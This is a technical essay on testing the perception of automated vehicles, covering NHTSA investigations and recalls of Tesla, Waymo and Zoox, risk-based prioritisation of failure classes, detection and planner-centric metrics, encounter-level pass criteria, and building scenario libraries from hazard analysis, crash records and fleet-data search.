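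Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which a driver must supervise, relies on cameras alone. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into FSD crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA identified nine such crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) records that NHTSA upgraded the case to a more detailed stage, EA26002, in March 2026. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the impaired visibility or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

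Tesla estimated that a later update to its degradation detection might have affected three of the nine incidents. It also told NHTSA that it had been unable to identify such crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, so the true number may be higher. In July 2026 the agency was still gathering evidence and had not concluded that a defect existed.

A test for this class has to score the detection of the vehicle ahead together with the system's report on its own visibility. The dangerous result is that the system fails to detect the vehicle and gives no timely warning. Tests of the system's visibility monitoring also have to vary how severe the fog or glare is.

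### Misread scenes and surfaces

Smoke and floodwater have no fixed outline, so they fit poorly into a world model made of boxes around objects. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox stated that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and that it had found no other event of this kind. Interference with first responders was a more familiar problem. A week before the recall, the top US auto safety official had described a "clear pattern" of it by driverless cars, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

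Waymo's problem with floodwater was different, because its car did detect the water. On 20 April 2026 the empty car identified a flooded section of a 40 mph road as potentially impassable, slowed down but drove on. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo left the cause blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The perception stack may have underestimated the depth, or the planner's rule for stopping may have been too weak. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive.

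Another Waymo filing is ambiguous in the same way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said its vehicles drove through freeway construction zones because they gave other hazards too much priority "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

Engineers should test these cases with pairs of similar scenes that require different responses, such as a shallow puddle and a deep flood, or steam from a drain and smoke from a burning building. They should also include emergency scenes without cones, since a system may have learned to depend on the cones.

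### False alarms

A car that brakes unnecessarily, for example at every puddle, can be hit from behind. NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE24015, after two Zoox test vehicles braked suddenly in daylight and the motorcyclists behind ran into them, causing minor injuries. Zoox later recalled software that could brake hard when a motorcycle approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk, according to CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E019000* (2025). In both situations the road user was real, so the software may have detected them correctly but misjudged where they were going. A test that counts only detections of nonexistent objects would miss this kind of false alarm.

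Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Most seemed to result from other drivers' mistakes. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, it was almost always by being too cautious, such as by stopping in the wrong place. In 48 crashes another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so it had not stopped needlessly. Although the review depends on Waymo's own crash reports, it is a reason to test for needless stops as seriously as for missed objects.

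Suitable test data include long recordings of uneventful driving with shadows, steam and blowing litter. Replay shows how often the stack reports a hazard, and closed-loop simulation shows how often the car brakes hard without reason. Engineers should run these tests alongside those for missed objects, because raising the confidence threshold for reporting a hazard reduces false alarms but increases misses. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about the visibility crashes, NHTSA asked how the rate of missed detections had changed with each update meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility.

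### Worse detection of some groups of people

An average can hide a group of people whom the detector misses more often. Suppose a test set contains 1,900 encounters with adults and 100 with children. If the detector misses 2% of the adults and 12% of the children, it misses 38 adults and 12 children, or 2.5% overall. It would meet a 3% limit on misses even though it misses children six times as often as adults.

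Differences like this can arise because children occupy fewer pixels, some people contrast less with the background, or the training images include few people in wheelchairs. The filings described above do not break down failures by people's age, height or skin colour, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

The test is to report the miss rate separately for each group and compare the groups in similar encounters. If most children in a library appear near schools in daylight and many adults appear at night, a simple comparison could make the detector look better at finding children than it is. Staged or simulated scenes avoid this problem because engineers can replace the person and leave everything else unchanged.

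### Ranking the classes

No project can test every class equally thoroughly. A simple way to set priorities is to multiply five estimates:

priority = *f* × *m* × *u* × *s* × *g*

- *f* is the number of encounters with the condition per million kilometres.
- *m* is the probability that the camera-based detector fails in such an encounter.
- *u* is the probability that nothing else recovers the failure, whether another sensor, the tracker, the planner or a supervising driver.
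- *s* is a weight for severity: here 1 for damage, 10 for an injury and 100 for a death.
- *g* is the probability that the existing tests would not reveal the failure.

The first four estimates give the expected harm. The last is there because a risk that the tests already reveal needs fixing more than further testing. The numbers below are invented for a car with cameras, lidar and radar.

| Class | *f* | *m* | *u* | *s* | *g* | Priority |
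|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain across the road | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Pedestrian in reflective strips at night | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Vehicle ahead lost in glare, fog or dust, without a warning | 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the pedestrian, 5 × 0.1 gives 0.5 misses per million kilometres. The rest of the system recovers from nine out of ten of these misses, which leaves 0.05. Multiplying by 100 for severity and 0.6 for the gap in the tests gives 3.0.

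In a real project, *f* can come from fleet recordings and *m* from a small pilot test. To estimate *u*, engineers can delete the correct detection from a simulation and see whether the car still avoids the collision. They should not assume that a human will step in. Uber relied on its operator in emergencies, but she was looking down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. To estimate *g*, engineers can check how many past failures on the road the test library would have caught at the time.

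Waymo's 16 collisions with barriers caused no injuries, which is consistent with a severity weight of 1. Tesla's nine crashes average 13 on the same scale, but that average may be inflated because regulators are more likely to hear about severe crashes than minor ones.

Estimates like these can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If chains were ten times as common, their priority would rise to 1.8, above the lost vehicle but still below the pedestrian. The order of the two lower classes is uncertain, so *f* is worth measuring before deciding between them. Even a low-ranked class is worth testing a little. A few tests with a chain take little effort and may show that *m* is much higher than assumed.

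### Camera-only and multi-sensor cars

Removing lidar and radar mainly affects *u*, the chance that nothing else compensates for the failure. The other estimates are unchanged in this illustration.

| Class | *u*, multi-sensor | Priority | *u*, camera-only | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain across the road | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Pedestrian in reflective strips at night | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
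| Vehicle ahead lost without a warning | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

The lost-vehicle class moves from second place to first because glare and dust can impair every forward camera at once. The chain class keeps almost the same priority because thin barriers are also difficult for lidar and radar, and Waymo's cars have hit chains despite having both.

Whether cameras alone are sufficient is disputed. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. In April 2025 it announced direct photon counting, a technique it said eliminates degradation from glare. It has also argued that its fleet, which covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, prepares FSD for any strange scenario, however rare. Another argument for cameras alone is that sensors can disagree, as when Uber's radar and lidar gave the same woman different labels, and the software then has to decide which one to rely on.

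However, the nine crashes happened in the conditions where a second type of sensor should help most. NHTSA has also asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents, so the title is weak evidence.

We cannot tell which design is safer overall from nine crashes without a comparison group. Extra sensors also do not always prevent collisions. Two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests had radar, so at least one of the two that usually hit the dummy had it. Smoke or dense fog can impair lidar as well as cameras. If that raised *u* for the lost vehicle from 0.02 to 0.2, the lost vehicle would have a priority of 5 in the multi-sensor car and rank first there too.

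For a camera-only car, I would put unnoticed degradation first until tests show that the rest of the system, including the driver, usually recovers. In this example it stays first as long as *u* is above 0.36. How much the driver helps depends heavily on the warning, and in 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked what evidence supported that change. Elon Musk has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If that describes the ODD, a test harness for FSD has to include fog, dust and direct sunlight.

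## Setting pass and fail criteria

Once engineers have ranked the failure classes, they should set a pass/fail limit for each test based on what the whole car has to achieve. Hawkins derives such a limit for stop signs, starting with a goal for the vehicle and ending with a score for the detector, but the link to safety weakens in the last steps.

### From a safety goal to a detector score

The acceptable probability of missing any one stop sign is the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles divided by the number it is likely to meet over that distance. Hawkins does not specify either number. Suppose the limit is 0.01 missed signs per 1,000 miles and the car meets 500 signs over that distance. The acceptable probability is then 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002, or one missed sign in 50,000.

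The camera records each sign in many frames, so the car does not need to detect it in every one. The system architect decides how many detections per sign the car needs to respond safely, and the car's speed and braking determine how far from the sign they must begin. In Hawkins's example, this reasoning leads to three safety requirements and a score for the trained model.

| Subject | Requirement |
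|---|---|
| Missed signs | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres |
| False detections | Report no stop sign where none exists, in more than 99% of frames |
| Position | Place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Model score | Reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs |

The 80-metre requirement can be checked against the stopping distance. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car braking gently at 2 m/s² stops in 13.9² / (2 × 2) = 48 metres. Allowing one second for tracking and deciding adds 14 metres, so the car must confirm the sign at least 62 metres away. That leaves 18 metres, or about 13 frames at 10 frames a second, to find it. At 80 km/h the same calculation gives 146 metres, so an 80-metre requirement would be far too short.

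The false-detection requirement is less clear. Its original wording, "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", could also be read as limiting the detector's confidence in a false report. Under the reading in the table, a detector could report a false sign in almost 1% of frames. At 10 frames a second, that is up to 360 false reports per hour, which is tolerable only if later software removes nearly all of them.

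### Overlap, precision, recall and average precision

The model score needs more explanation. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a reported box fits the true one:

IoU = shared area / total area covered by the two boxes

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Two equal boxes offset by half their width have an IoU of 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The harness counts a reported box as correct if its IoU with the labeled box reaches a threshold such as 0.5.

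Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If the test frames contain 100 stop signs and the detector reports 95, of which 90 are correct, its precision is 90 / 95 ≈ 95% and its recall is 90 / 100 = 90%. Changing the confidence threshold usually raises one and lowers the other.

Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. To calculate its simplest version, testers sort the reports from most to least confident, note the precision at each correct report, add these values and divide by the number of real objects. For example, if there are four real signs and the detector's five sorted reports are correct, correct, false, correct and false, the precision at the correct reports is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed sign contributes 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP)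 is the mean of AP over all classes, so it can hide poor performance on one class.

Hawkins chose mAP because it combines missed, false and misplaced signs in one number, but requires developers to justify the claim that a score of 0.90 satisfies the three safety requirements, which it does not always do. For example, a detector that finds 92% of the signs with no false reports has an AP of 0.92, so it meets the model requirement of 0.90 but fails the 95% safety requirement.

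Position is a bigger problem, because IoU compares boxes in the image, while the requirement is in metres on the road. A sign 0.75 metres wide, seen from 80 metres by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 0.75 × 1,000 / 80 = 9.4 pixels wide in the image. A box that is one pixel too wide still has an IoU of 0.90. But if the software estimates distance from the sign's width, it will place the sign almost 8 metres too close. Testers should therefore measure position error directly, in metres.

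### The same 95%, with different consequences

At 50 km/h the car covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in 5.8 seconds, and at 10 frames a second the camera records about 58 frames. Over 1,000 approaches it records about 58,000 frames, and a detector that meets the 95% requirement may miss 2,900 of them, in any combination.

| Detector | Frames missed | Score | Likely result in 1,000 approaches |
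|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering | About 3 scattered frames in every approach | 95% | The car stops every time |
| Interrupted | A quarter of the frames, in one unbroken run, in one approach in five | 95% | The car may lose track of the sign 200 times |
| Skipping | Every frame of one sign in twenty | 95% | The car drives past 50 signs |

The skipping detector misses signs 2,500 times as often as the illustrative goal of one in 50,000 allows. The 95% requirement is less strict than it looks because misses in successive frames are not independent: the branch that covers a sign in one frame usually covers it in the next. If misses were independent, the chance of missing ten particular frames in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Because they are not, the 58 frames are closer to one test than to 58, which also matters for deciding how many recordings are enough.

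### Criteria for a whole encounter

The remedy is to score each encounter (one complete approach to a sign) on a few properties that affect whether the car can stop.

**First detection distance** is the distance at which a stable track first appears in the world model. For the car above, the limit is 62 metres. If a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 40 metres away, no detector can meet that limit, so the harness also needs a time limit that starts when the sign becomes visible.

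**Longest gap.** Trackers bridge short gaps in detection by extrapolating an object's position. The simple tracker in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) deletes a track after one second without a detection. Such a tracker would lose the sign during the interrupted detector's gaps of about 1.4 seconds. Limiting gaps to half a second would leave a margin.

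**Track stability.** Once confirmed, an object should keep its identity and class, and its estimated position should not jump. The Uber crash in Tempe showed how harmful changing labels can be even when the sensors keep detecting the person. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also treats a drop in confidence after an initial gain as a failure. In one of its cases, at night in rain, confidence fluctuated this way and the researchers classed the result as unsafe.

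An encounter passes only if it meets every limit. The overall result is the share of encounters that pass, which engineers can compare directly with the permitted rate of missed signs. They measure false alarms as the number of confirmed false tracks per 1,000 miles.

Existing tracking scores are only a partial substitute. Hoss and colleagues describe a common score that counts an object as "mostly tracked" if it is tracked for more than 80% of its lifetime. A sign would still qualify if the tracker lost it for the last 15 of 80 metres. The public nuScenes tracking benchmark reports the longest gap and the time to start a track, but as averages, which can hide the few encounters that end in a collision.

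### Matching rules decide what counts as a miss

All these criteria depend on the test oracle, the rule or reference that decides whether an output is correct. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that determine whether a report counts as a true positive, a false positive or a false negative. In one of its examples, the detector finds only the rear end of a truck. If the truck is 12 metres long and the reported box covers the last 4 metres, the centres of the two boxes are 4 metres apart and their IoU is 0.33. Whether a match requires centres within 2 metres or an IoU of at least 0.5, the harness records both a missed truck and a false object, although the detection is sufficient for a car behind the truck.

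A full-length box placed 1.5 metres too far ahead has an IoU of 0.78 and passes, even though the car behind has less room than its world model shows. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes comparing the corners of the boxes instead of their centres, and scoring only objects that are not hidden and that matter for planning.

Several other choices on the checklist can change the result without any change in the detector.

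| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Must the classes agree? | A cyclist reported in the right place as a pedestrian is either a correct detection with a wrong label, or a miss plus a false detection |
| Can one report match two objects? | One box over two cyclists gives either one miss or none |
| Do hidden objects count? | A cyclist behind a truck is either a miss or outside the test |
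| Which area counts? | A pedestrian far from the road may be outside the test area while running towards the junction |
| Which time counts? | If processing takes 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres between the image and the output |

Hoss concludes that nobody can define misses and false detections fully objectively, because the reference depends on labelling judgements and no complete definition of a road user exists. (Plainly faulty labels are a separate problem that library checks have to catch.) This subjectivity is a good reason to write down the matching rules before the test and keep them fixed between versions. Engineers can also repeat the scoring with a stricter and a looser distance limit. If the verdict changes, they should inspect the borderline cases before relying on it.

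### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Even with sensible matching, a plain count gives a missed car 50 metres away in another lane the same weight as one directly ahead. The nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after the dataset of city driving it comes with, is only a partial improvement:

NDS = ½ × [mAP + average of (1 − min(1, error))]

The average covers several types of error in correctly matched boxes, such as position and orientation. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) removed five vehicles at a time from real scenes and found that NDS stayed about the same whether those vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

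Their alternative is planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go, given a map and a list of objects. For each test scene they run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and compare the predicted positions *x* at each future time *t*:

PKL = Σ_*t* D_KL( *p*(*x_t* | true objects) ‖ *p*(*x_t* | detected objects) )

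D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. As a simplified example, suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping when a pedestrian is in the object list and 10% when the pedestrian is missing. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76. If omitting a parked car behind the vehicle lowers the chance of stopping only from 90% to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002.

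Philion and colleagues then chose 75 scenes in which NDS and PKL differed on which set of errors was more dangerous. Online workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is moderate evidence at best, since some workers' comments showed that they had misunderstood the task, and nobody measured collisions.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares detection scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The paper's own score requires a reported box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object is. This score and NDS each had a correlation of 0.81 with the collision rate, compared with 0.70 for mAP. The average of the paper's score and NDS had a correlation of 0.93. The two scores therefore seem to capture different errors, which is a reason not to replace one summary score with another.

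Other metrics estimate the consequences from simple physics. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate the hardest braking that the car would need at any point while it misses an object. For a stationary object at distance *R*, with the car at speed *v* and a reaction time *t*, the required braking is

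*a* = *v*² / (2 × (*R* − *v* × *t*))

The paper assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h must then brake at 2.7 m/s² if a stopped car is still missing from its world model at 40 metres, which the paper classes as moderate braking. At 20 metres it must brake at 6.1 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. For false objects, the paper multiplies the average braking demand by its duration to get the speed lost unnecessarily. On one dataset, the CenterPoint detector produced more false car tracks than a rival pipeline (40,172 against 36,239) but caused a third less unnecessary braking, because its false objects disappeared sooner.

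Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. The rest still need checking because the collision test ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find cases to examine, not to certify a car. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also weights misses by potential collision damage, and *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane errors in one safety score.

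### High scores that still end in a collision

Sadeghi and colleagues looked for the most serious perception errors that can still receive a good score. They ran two planners through five simulated traffic scenarios and altered the list of objects that each planner received. First they removed one vehicle at a time to find those whose absence caused a collision, and then they shortened the gap in detections as far as they could while the collision still happened. Finally, a random search restored more detections and added small errors in position and orientation. It kept a change only if the score rose and the car still broke a driving rule.

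Sadeghi and colleagues tuned a driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples per scenario of a leading detector's typical errors. They then found errors that still caused collisions, most of which scored above the 99th percentile of that detector's results on real recordings. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection among 390 and an average position error of 6 centimetres were enough to cause a collision, with a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 0.98.

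These combinations may be very rare. When the researchers disturbed them at random, most soon stopped causing failures, and nobody can yet calculate their total probability. Even so, meeting an NDS threshold does not guarantee safe driving. Limits on gaps and detection distance would also miss the left-turn case, because its only gap was a single frame. The weakness is partly in the planner, so the combined system needs closed-loop tests with their own pass criteria.

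### The case against planner-based metrics

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, propose a metric that uses a planner to score perception, but warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. In one of their tests, a car travelling at 14 metres per second fails to detect a stationary obstacle. For a planner that limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, this failure matters most at 30 metres, which is about the car's stopping distance. At 20 metres the car would hit the obstacle even with perfect perception, so the metric gives the failure less weight. A planner that brakes at up to 6 m/s² can stop in about 20 metres, so the same failure has a different importance.

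This is reasonable for explaining a collision but awkward for approving a detector. A supplier could turn a fail into a pass by changing only the planner. A miss at 20 metres still matters, because even late braking makes the impact less severe.

Li and Yang also object to PKL measuring harm by the change in the car's planned movement. A falsely detected cone may force a long but safe detour, while another error may shift the path only slightly and make the car hit something. Their metric compares how the planner values its options given the true objects and given the detected ones. When the two metrics differed on which of two scenes was worse, ten human drivers agreed with Li and Yang's ranking in 61% of cases.

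Formal driving rules can make the criteria less dependent on one planner. Hoss and colleagues describe proposals to use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of equations for safe distances and responses. The harness calculates which actions are safe according to the world model and which are safe according to the reference. If the first set contains an action missing from the second, the perception error could be dangerous with any planner that follows the rules. In 2021 this approach was still mostly theoretical.

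Encounter limits are the more practical pass criteria for a supplier that does not control the planner. The supplier can then use braking-based metrics to rank the failures, and closed-loop tests to check the detector with each planner it will work with.

### Checks that need no labels

A fleet records far more data than people can label. Testers can still find some errors without labels, because the system's outputs contradict each other. For example, if the system detects a car in the middle of a clear road, loses it, and detects it again a tenth of a second later, at least one of those outputs is wrong.

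*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which can express such rules precisely enough for a computer to check. A rule might require that every car reported with at least 80% confidence, and well away from the edge of the image, overlaps a car box in the next frame with an IoU of at least 0.3. *PerceMon* (2021) describes two related languages. Timed Quality Temporal Logic can compare later frames with a chosen moment, and Spatio-temporal Quality Logic adds operations on the boxes. Both work with any number of objects per frame, which older logics for control systems could not do.

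Comparing sensors gives another check. If the radar tracks something solid ahead and the camera shows an empty lane, at least one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that disagreement alone does not identify the faulty sensor. It suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement, then checking which sensor departs from the prediction.

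However, agreement is weak evidence that the output is right. The flickering detector would violate a consistency rule on almost every approach, even though the car stops every time. The skipping detector would pass, because the rule only catches signs that appear in the output and then disappear. Radar would not help much because it cannot read the sign. Label-free checks are therefore best for searching large recordings and choosing scenes for people to label, and a low number of violations should not count as a pass.

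### When the model outputs no object list

Some end-to-end models, which go from sensor data to a planned path, also produce intermediate detections that testers can score as before. When Liao and colleagues trained the detector in one such model, SparseDrive, to concentrate on the parts of objects nearest the car, the model's collision rate fell by nearly 30%. This suggests that intermediate detections can matter for safety, but a correct detection does not prove that the planned path depends on it.

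If there are no detections to score, the harness has to test how the car behaves. Sadeghi and colleagues express each driving rule as a number calculated from a complete run, where a negative value is a failure. They did not apply this to end-to-end models, but such rules work for any car whose path the harness can record. For a stop sign, the number could be the distance left to the stop line when the car comes to rest. Other rules can limit how hard the car brakes and how close it comes to road users.

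When the car stops, the model may have reacted to the junction or to a car ahead rather than to the sign. To check, engineers can run the same simulated approach with and without the sign. If the car stops both times, the test has not shown that the model uses the sign. If it drives through both times, the model has failed, although the cause could be a missed sign or a bad decision. Engineers can then vary where the sign becomes visible to find how early the car must see it, which is the closest equivalent to a first detection distance.

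Vision-language-action models can describe their reasoning in words as well as plan a path, so testers can also check whether the two match. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests this. According to human labels, the reasoning and path were inconsistent for 7 of 9 unsafe paths and 19 of 91 safe ones. The best automatic monitor, which used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, reached an F1 score of 0.82 at finding inconsistencies (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The link to safety is uncertain because only nine paths were unsafe. Most inconsistent paths were also safe, so an inconsistency is a reason to examine a run rather than to fail it. The check can also miss perception errors, because a model that misses a stop sign, states that the road is clear and drives on is still consistent.

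## Building the scenario library

Pass criteria need encounters to apply to. A team collects these in a scenario library, a maintained, labelled and searchable collection of driving situations for use as tests. Hazard analysis is a sensible starting point because it needs no recordings. Crash and recall records then add failures that really happened, and searches of the fleet's recordings add the variety of ordinary roads. (Synthetic scenarios can fill some of the remaining gaps.)

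### Hazard analysis with guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. Engineers divide a plant into parts, list each part's parameters, such as pressure, and combine every parameter with guide words like "no", "more" and "reverse". Experts then work out what each combination, for example "more pressure", would mean in that part and what harm it could do.

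In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to computer vision (CV). They followed light from its source, through the air and off objects, to the camera and the algorithm, and divided this path into seven parts with 52 parameters in total. Applying each of 17 guide words, such as "more", to each parameter gave 884 combinations. After a year's work, they had a public checklist of 947 hazards. For example, "light source, intensity, more" became the overexposure of lit objects, and "objects, positions, spatially periodic" became a regular row of similar objects, which software can confuse with one another.

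To use the checklist, a team removes the entries that do not apply to its system and looks for the others in its data. In a trial with stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the images of two cameras, six experts kept 289 entries and searched three public datasets for them. KITTI, a set of road scenes, contained the most hazards, but only 76 of the 289 (26%). Many effects involving several light sources, the air or the sensor were missing from all three.

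The hazards made the task harder. Zendel and colleagues outlined them in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The share of wrong pixels inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in whole images. Boxes of similar size at random positions had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the area does not explain the difference. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017) later reported the same tendency with nine algorithms and five datasets. Both studies tested stereo matching, so they are weaker evidence about pedestrian detectors.

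In the trial, KITTI's laser scanner supplied a reference distance for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in hazard areas, because reflective and very dark surfaces are also hard for lasers to measure. Library entries for hazards with such surfaces may need reference distances from another source.

The checklist does not give frequencies. It is also based on how an image forms, so it is probably more useful for identifying problems like glare than objects like a mattress on the carriageway.

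### Scenarios from sensor physics

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) starts from how each sensor works. It lists factors that can disturb perception, such as dirt on the sensor, wet roads and the colour of an object. A matrix for each type of sensor links these factors to the physical principles through which they cause errors.

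One such principle is that a strong radar reflection can mask a weak one, as when a motorcycle rides beside a truck. The power *P* that returns from an object is

*P* = *P_t* × *G*² × λ² × σ / ((4π)³ × *r*⁴)

where *P_t* is the transmitted power, *G* the antenna gain, λ the wavelength, *r* the distance and σ the radar cross section, which measures how strongly the object reflects. Suppose that σ is 100 square metres for the truck and 1 for the motorcycle. At the same distance and angle, the truck's reflection is 100 times as strong. Because power falls with the fourth power of distance, the motorcycle would have to be about three times closer to match it. Engineers next list what changes σ and *r*, such as the type and position of each vehicle, and set a realistic range for each. Finally, they combine these ranges with a traffic situation to get a test.

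If several factors affect the sensor through the same principle, the framework lets the team test just one of them, as long as the tested range is at least as severe as anything in the ODD. This greatly reduces the number of tests, but the justification is based on the sensor's physics. A learned detector may work in fog but fail in heavy snow that reduces contrast by the same amount, because its training images included fog but not snow. Teams with learned components should therefore run at least a few tests with the other factors.

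Projects can add to the list of principles. A Japanese project that applied the method to a bus route in Hitachi added a radar principle, a lidar principle and a camera scenario, according to a document from METI, Japan's economy ministry.

The association uses real traffic data to set ranges for traffic movements. For a car that cuts in, it estimates how often each combination of speeds and distances occurs and keeps the combinations above a chosen probability. These ranges are easier to defend than an engineer's guess. However, the framework covers only events that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so an unforeseen kind of object stays outside it until somebody reports one. ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, also treats perception as a separate source of critical scenarios, alongside traffic and vehicle control.

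### Crashes, recalls and disengagements

Every known failure within the ODD should lead to at least one library entry. Waymo's 16 collisions with chains and gates justify a group of entries on thin barriers. The investigation of the Tempe crash is detailed enough for engineers to reconstruct the encounter almost second by second. Most records are much less detailed, and may give the road and the direction of travel but leave out the pedestrian's clothing, the height of the sun and what the sensors recorded. Engineers should enter a range for each unknown instead of inventing a single value.

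Crash databases are a good check on a list of traffic movements. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association compared its eight pedestrian scenarios with the crash patterns in several databases. Only two patterns had no match, and both involved cars reversing in places such as car parks. But these patterns cover only who moved where, so even a complete match would not establish whether the library includes glare or unusual clothing.

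A disengagement occurs when automated driving stops and a human takes over. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and test cars usually have the sensor data from them. However, whether one occurs depends partly on how cautious the driver is. If the stack misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the driver has no reason to take over, so the failure produces no disengagement record.

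### Triggers and disagreement in fleet recordings

Fleet recordings contain many of these silent failures, but a car records far more than it can upload. A trigger is a small program in the car that saves the seconds before and after a chosen event, such as hard braking or an object that first appears at close range. A particularly useful trigger detects when a human driver brakes while the world model shows an empty road. Triggers take little compute, but each one finds only the kind of event its author anticipated.

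After a drive, engineers can run several models on the same recording and save the frames where the models disagree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* uses disagreement within an ensemble of models to assess perception in bad weather and with hidden objects, and engineers can use the same signal to select test candidates. An offline model can also use later frames. If it identifies a pedestrian 20 metres away, it can trace her back through earlier frames to when she was 60 metres away and show where the car's own detector missed her. The label-free comparison of camera and radar can select frames too. Objects that all the models miss still go unnoticed, and such misses are more likely if the models were trained on the same data.

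Hazard analysis can also guide data mining. In *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, Zendel (2023) proposes classifiers that recognise visual hazards and preselect frames from raw recordings.

### Searching by description

Embedding search lets an engineer look for something specific. As in the learned map of Byun and colleagues, a neural network gives similar frames similar lists of numbers, here called embeddings. It converts a text description or a few example images in the same way. The search then ranks all frames by cosine similarity, which for a query *q* and a frame *x* is

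similarity = (*q* · *x*) / (|*q*| × |*x*|)

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for rare objects on the road. It combined 423,798 frames from 11 existing driving datasets, and annotators searched every frame for 90 rare categories, including wheelchairs, boat trailers and animal statues. Annotation took eight months and more than a minute per frame, or over 7,000 hours in total. The 344,966 training and validation frames contain 513,265 labelled boxes, but each of the 30 rarest categories appears in fewer than 250 of those frames.

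The main score is mean average precision, calculated as for detectors but with ranked images in place of ranked boxes.

| Search method | Text query | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without training on SearchAD | 14.27% | 8.31% |
| BLIP2, a vision-language model, without that training | 9.14% | 7.95% |
| BLIP2 after that training | 12.06% | 11.13% |

The searches are useful despite these low scores. If 50 images in a collection show a category, one measure is the share of them that appears in the first 50 results. The best text search averaged 18%, which would be nine of the 50. In a collection of 345,000 images, 50 random picks would contain fewer than 0.01 of them on average. A search is therefore a good way to find some examples of a rare object, but it can't be relied on to show that a collection contains no more.

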